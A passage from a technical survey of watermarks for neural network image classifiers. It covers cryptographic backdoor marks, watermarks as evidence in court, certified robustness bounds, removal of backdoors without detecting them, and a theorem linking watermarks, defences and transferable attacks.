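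Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, move the watermark outside the network. Their system runs a signature checker in parallel with an ordinary classifier. The checker replaces the classifier's answer with a secret label only when a query comes with a valid signature from the owner. Accuracy was 92.26% on CIFAR-10 and 80.11% on ImageNet, the same as without the checker. The system gave the secret label to all 100 trigger images when they came with valid signatures, and to 14 on CIFAR-10 and none on ImageNet when they didn't.

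Only the holder of the secret signing key can produce these signatures, so a false accuser cannot forge them. A false claim against an independent model would fail because that model has no checker for the accuser's key. This protection is as strong as the signature scheme, which makes it much better than protection that depends on how neural networks happen to behave.

The mark does not protect against extraction, as Ngo and colleagues concede. Customers' queries carry no valid signatures, so the answers contain no trace of the checker for a copy to learn. Ngo and colleagues suggest limiting queries or requiring users to prove their identity. Their proof that the mark survives changes to the classifier assumes that a thief leaves the checker in place, but a thief who has the whole program could look for it and delete it.

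Because the signature checker has nothing in common with the task, it is harder to forge than EWE's watermark but more easily lost during model extraction.

### Watermarks as evidence in court

A court would probably want to know how often a watermark test wrongly identifies an independent model as stolen. American judges assess expert evidence by the Daubert factors. *AI Takes the Stand*, an article on AI evidence in white-collar cases, lists these as whether the method can be tested, has passed peer review, has a known or potential error rate, and is widely accepted by the relevant scientists. Courts have admitted software that interprets mixed DNA samples when experts could calculate its error rates and compare its output with that of other programs.

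The error rate that an owner measures for a watermark on independent models applies only if the owner prepared the trigger set honestly. The table above shows how far the rate can rise otherwise. An expert would therefore have to explain where the trigger set came from as well as how many labels matched.

In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) applied the Daubert factors to three watermarks for text written by language models and concluded that they are not ready for forensic use. Marks in text raise different problems from marks in classifiers, so this result does not carry over directly. On model watermarks, the Alan Turing Institute's *Model Watermarking and Theft Detection* describes the legal rules on such evidence as still evolving and advises that a theft claim may need other evidence too. Mondaq's *Who Owns the Machine's Mind*, a legal commentary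 from India, calls for legal reform alongside the technical tools. The trusted registry that FIT-Print depends on does not yet exist, though Shao and colleagues suggest that patent and copyright offices or AI regulators could run one.

A Chinese court has ruled on model copying in a case that did not involve a watermark. Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, accused the company Yiruike of using Douyin's model for turning photographs into comic-style pictures. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin on 31 March 2025. China Law & Practice's *In the News* (2025) describes the judgment as the first in China to protect a model's structure and parameters under the Anti-Unfair Competition Law. The court did not find copyright infringement, according to the OECD's *China's First AI Model Infringement Case* (2026).

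According to the National Law Review, the court relied on a direct comparison of the two models, found their architectures and the data in their convolutional layers highly similar, and noted that Yiruike had failed to submit evidence of substantial differences. Such a comparison would reveal little about an extracted copy, so the owner would have to rely on the copy's behaviour. If a court then expected the accused developer to explain a watermark match, as this court expected Yiruike to explain the similarities, an innocent developer would need good records of where the training images and labels came from.

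## What has been proved about classifier watermarks

A theorem can cover every attack of a certain kind, including ones nobody has invented yet, whereas an experiment can only show that a watermark survives the attacks tried. But a theorem needs assumptions about the attacker or the task, and many theorems about classifier watermarks don't cover an attacker who trains a new network on the source model's outputs.

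### A mark that survives small changes to the parameters

In *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (2022), Bansal, Chiang and colleagues guarantee that a watermark survives any change to the parameters below a certain size, even if the attacker picks the most damaging direction. They measure size by Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the parameters.

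Bansal and colleagues certify a smoothed watermark success rate because a direct proof for a deep network would be very hard. To compute this rate, the owner makes many noisy versions of the suspect model by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter, then takes the median of their success rates.

Let h(θ) be the smoothed rate at parameters θ, and let q(θ) be the rate that all but a share Φ(−ε/σ) of the noisy versions reach, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Then for every change δ shorter than ε,

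h(θ + δ) ≥ q(θ)

With σ = 1 and ε = 1, Φ(−1) is about 16%. If 84% of the noisy versions match at least 51 of 100 trigger labels, the median number of matches stays at 51 or higher after any change of length less than 1.

The proof depends on how much a probability can change when the centre of a bell curve moves. Suppose a model has one parameter, equal to 0, and the mark fails whenever the noisy value exceeds 1, which happens in 16% of the noisy versions. If an attacker moves the parameter to 1, the mark fails in half of them. After any smaller move it fails in fewer than half, so the median version still has the mark. With millions of parameters, the values at which the mark fails can form a region of any shape. But among all regions with a 16% probability before the move, a half-space facing the direction of the move gains the most probability, as in the one-parameter case.

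To get a high smoothed rate, the owner adds noise to the parameters while training on the trigger set. The table shows the certified rates for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with stamped text as the trigger.

| Noise σ | Test accuracy (%) | Certified rate at length 0.6 (%) | At 0.8 | At 1.0 | At 1.2 | At 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 86.00 | 100 | 93 | 51 | 5 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 84.56 | 100 | 97 | 63 | 13 | 0 |
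| 1.2 | 84.18 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 74 | 24 |

Without the added noise, accuracy was 89.3%, so even the weakest of these certificates reduced it by 3.3 percentage points. On MNIST the loss was only 0.1 points, but the certified rate fell from 95% at length 0.4 to 3% at 0.8.

These lengths are large for a deliberately harmful change. On CIFAR-10, a change of length 1 can cut accuracy to 67.1%, and one of length 1.8 can cut it to 8.4%, so Bansal and colleagues see no point in certifying beyond 1.8. But ordinary training can move the parameters much further without harm. One pass of fine-tuning moved them by 2.85 at a low learning rate and by 19.93 at a rate ten times higher.

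The owner also needs the suspect model's parameters to compute the smoothed rate, so the guarantee doesn't cover a test that only queries the model. After 50 passes of fine-tuning at the low learning rate on CIFAR-10, the smoothed rate was still 100%, but the ordinary rate had fallen to 9.4%.

A thief could defeat the smoothed test without changing any of the model's answers. In a plain network whose layers replace negative values with zero, the thief can divide one layer's weights and biases by 1,000 and multiply the next layer's weights by 1,000. Every output stays the same, but the test's noise, if its size is unchanged, is now too large for the first layer. This does not contradict the theorem, because the rescaling moves the parameters much further than ε.

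### The distance to an extracted copy

An extracted copy starts from fresh random parameters, so its parameters need not end up near the source model's. *Probabilistically Robust Watermarking of Neural Networks* (Pautov, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2024) reports the distance between a ResNet-34 and extracted copies with the same architecture. On CIFAR-10 it was about 45 with soft labels and 55 with hard labels, and on CIFAR-100 it was about 82. Bansal and colleagues used different networks, but these distances are far too large for a certificate of length 1 to cover.

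In the same comparison, the certified mark had a success rate of 95.67% in the CIFAR-10 source model but 7.67% in soft-label copies and 6.33% in hard-label ones. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not resist training from scratch. Their "distillation" attacks start from the owner's parameters, so the mark's 100% success rate after soft-label distillation on CIFAR-10 shows that it survives further training, not that it survives extraction.

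Pautov and colleagues tried to get closer to a guarantee for extracted copies. They leave the source model unchanged and blend pairs of images from different classes, keeping a blend if the model assigns it to a third class. They then make 64 noisy versions of the source model and keep only the blends that all 64 label the same way. For one such image, a standard confidence bound implies that a new noisy version has at least a 0.94 probability of giving the same label.

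Their lemma extends this bound to the whole trigger set, but only with a probability of at least 0.95ⁿ for n images. With the 100 images they used, that is 0.6%, so the lemma guarantees very little. A stricter confidence level for each image would raise the overall confidence to 95% while lowering the bound only to about 0.88. The lemma also doesn't account for the images having been selected with the same 64 versions. If every candidate had an agreement probability of 0.9, about one in 850 would pass by chance, and every image that passed would violate the bound. The owner could avoid this by checking the selected images on new noisy versions.

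Even a corrected lemma would cover only noisy versions within a distance of 40. The real copies were further away, so the evidence for them is experimental. On CIFAR-10, copies extracted with soft labels matched 85.1% of the labels, and those extracted with hard labels matched 73.7%. Independent models trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set matched 53% to 58%, so an owner would need a high decision threshold.

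### A guarantee based on the copy's outputs

Karim and colleagues use the difference between the source model's and the copy's outputs on a fixed set of inputs, and make no assumption about the copy's parameters or how the attacker trained it. Each bit of their message is the sign of a score computed from averages of a model's outputs on those inputs. If a bit's score is 0.30 in the source model and can differ by at most 0.20 in the copy, it must stay positive, so the bit survives.

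For the mark in the representations, Karim and colleagues average over the inputs before they bound the difference, which lets errors on different inputs cancel. They certified 50 to 60 of the 64 bits in each of ten CIFAR-100 copies trained to imitate the representations. Certifying 46 is enough to guarantee detection at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. When they bounded the error on each input separately, they could not certify any bits.

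None of the bounds certified a single bit for the mark in the class scores, although the mark was detectable in every copy trained on those scores. The bounds are much too pessimistic because they do not account for errors in different classes cancelling out.

The owner needs the copy's outputs to calculate any of these bounds, and could use the same outputs to read the mark directly. The theorem therefore helps explain why a mark survived in a particular copy, but an owner can't use it to predict whether a mark will survive. A copy that closely imitates the source model on the attacker's queries may still differ too much from it on the owner's inputs.

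### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Other theorems favour the attacker. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) then proved that for some tasks a user can remove any backdoor without detecting it. The paper is about malicious backdoors, but its definition covers any deliberate choice among equally accurate models, which includes a trigger-set watermark.

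They call a removal procedure secure if its result is essentially the same whichever accurate model it starts from. In the simplest example, the model predicts a number, and the correct answer is close to a linear function of the input. Suppose the correct answer is 2x + 1 and the user wants the answer at x = 0, where there may be a backdoor. The user queries the model at two random points, 0.4 and 0.9, and gets 1.8 and 2.8. Extending the line through these answers back to 0 gives 1, without using the model's own answer at 0. The user repeats this with other points and takes the median, so a few false answers do no harm.

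The user picks two points on a line through the input of interest. Each point, taken alone, must be uniformly distributed over the possible inputs, or the backdoor's designer could corrupt the model at the points the user is likely to pick. The procedure needs no labelled data, and the number of queries does not grow with the number of input features, n. But to guarantee an error of at most δ, it needs a model whose error is at most δ/20n on most inputs. The designer can still influence the answer within the error δ, so a watermark made of very small numerical shifts might survive.

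Another theorem by Goldwasser and colleagues applies to classifiers whose inputs are strings of +1s and −1s. A Fourier coefficient of such a classifier measures how strongly its label correlates with the product of a particular subset of the inputs. They assume that some function whose non-zero coefficients are all large, such as a shallow decision tree, comes close to the correct labels. Every accurate model must then have substantial coefficients for the same subsets. The user finds these subsets by querying the model with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, then re-estimates the coefficients from correctly labelled examples. The resulting classifier doesn't depend on which accurate model the user queried, so it can't carry the watermark.

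For some of these functions, the procedure takes less work than learning from scratch. But the theorem requires labels of this special form and uniformly distributed inputs. Photographs are not uniformly distributed, and their labels may not have this form.

### Watermark, defence or transferable attack

Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* that every learnable classification task allows at least one of three things: a watermark, a defence against adversarial inputs, or a transferable attack. They define each as a game between Alice and Bob, who can only use circuits (networks of elementary logic operations) of limited size. A model counts as accurate if its error rate is at most ε.

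- **Watermark.** Alice trains an accurate model and prepares secret queries. She gives Bob both, including the model's parameters. Bob can neither answer the queries with an error of 2ε or less nor tell them from ordinary inputs. Someone with Alice's resources who trains a model from scratch can answer them that well.
- **Defence.** Bob trains an accurate model, and Alice studies it before she picks her queries. Either the model's error on them is at most 7ε or Bob recognises the attack. He must not raise the alarm on ordinary inputs.
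- **Transferable attack.** Alice prepares queries that look ordinary. Whatever model Bob trains, his error on them is above 2ε.

All these requirements hold only with certain probabilities. Transferable attacks are an extreme form of the adversarial images that Liu and colleagues used to make false ownership claims.

The proof combines the first two games. Alice chooses a model and queries, and Bob receives either her queries or ordinary inputs, with equal probability. If he gets Alice's queries, he wins by answering them well or by recognising them. If he gets ordinary inputs, he must answer them well without flagging them as Alice's. He also wins whenever Alice's model is inaccurate. There are finitely many circuits of a given size, so the game has an equilibrium in which each player chooses circuits at random, with probabilities that are optimal against the other player's strategy.

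If Bob wins at least 19 times in 24 at this equilibrium, he can build a defence by training an accurate model and running his winning strategy alongside it. He raises the alarm if the strategy does, or if the strategy's answers differ from the model's on more than a fraction 3ε of the queries.

If Bob wins less often, Alice has queries that he cannot reliably answer or recognise. These queries form a watermark if a model trained from scratch with Alice's resources can answer them, and a transferable attack if it cannot.

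The best randomized strategy may require mixing many circuits. For circuits of size s, a mixture of about s log s of them is good enough, and combining these into one circuit gives a size of about s², ignoring logarithmic factors. In the theorem, the watermark's owner can therefore use a circuit of size S, while the thief's circuit must be smaller than about √S / log S.

### How the theorem's watermark differs from a trigger set

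In this theorem, the evidence of theft is that Bob answers the queries badly, whereas with EWE it is that the suspect model gives one particular wrong label. A poorly trained independent model would rarely give EWE's target label, but it could fail Alice's test, which only requires that *some* way of training from scratch would pass. Her queries must also look like ordinary inputs, so they can't be abstract images or contain conspicuous white squares.

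Bob may use any method within his limit, including extraction, but the limit is very low. If Alice's circuit has 10¹² operations, Bob's has at most a few tens of thousands, ignoring constant factors. Real thieves have far more computation available, since extraction can take about as much as the original training.

The formal guarantee is also much weaker than a court would want. An honestly trained model passes Alice's test with probability at least 21/24, but a thief may pass with probability up to 19/24. Alice's own model needs to be accurate with probability only 10/24. Which of the three possibilities holds may also vary with input size, so the theorem guarantees only that one of them holds for at least a third of sizes.

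Głuch and colleagues also constructed tasks with each property. Some depend on the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. When this is bounded, a defence exists against every attacker, however powerful. For any VC dimension d, there is also a task with a watermark, so a watermark and a defence can exist for the same task. However, the thief in this result is limited to a circuit of size d/100, while the owner's is of order d/ε. At an error rate ε of 1%, the owner's circuit is about 10,000 times as large, again ignoring constants.

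Their example of a transferable attack uses encryption. The task is to decide which side of a line a point on a circle is on, and half the points are encrypted. Alice learns roughly where the line is and sends encrypted points close to it. Bob can't tell these from other encrypted points, and he doesn't have the resources to locate the line precisely enough to classify them. This task allows several correct outputs for one input, so the main theorem doesn't cover it.

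### Questions left to experiment

None of these theorems gives a minimum watermark success rate for a deep network that an attacker trains from scratch on queries they choose. Proving one would require an assumption about how the attacker trains the copy, because networks that fit the same answers can still differ on the trigger set. The linear theorem in *Class-feature Watermark* assumes least-squares fitting, but no comparably simple rule describes what a deep network learns.

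Experiments are therefore still needed to test EWE's central claim, that a copy must learn the mark's features to learn the task. They are also needed to measure how much accuracy an attacker must give up to remove the mark and, for most schemes, how often independent models match the trigger set. The theorem of Głuch and colleagues doesn't help an owner choose a scheme, because it doesn't establish which of its three possibilities holds for a task such as CIFAR-10.
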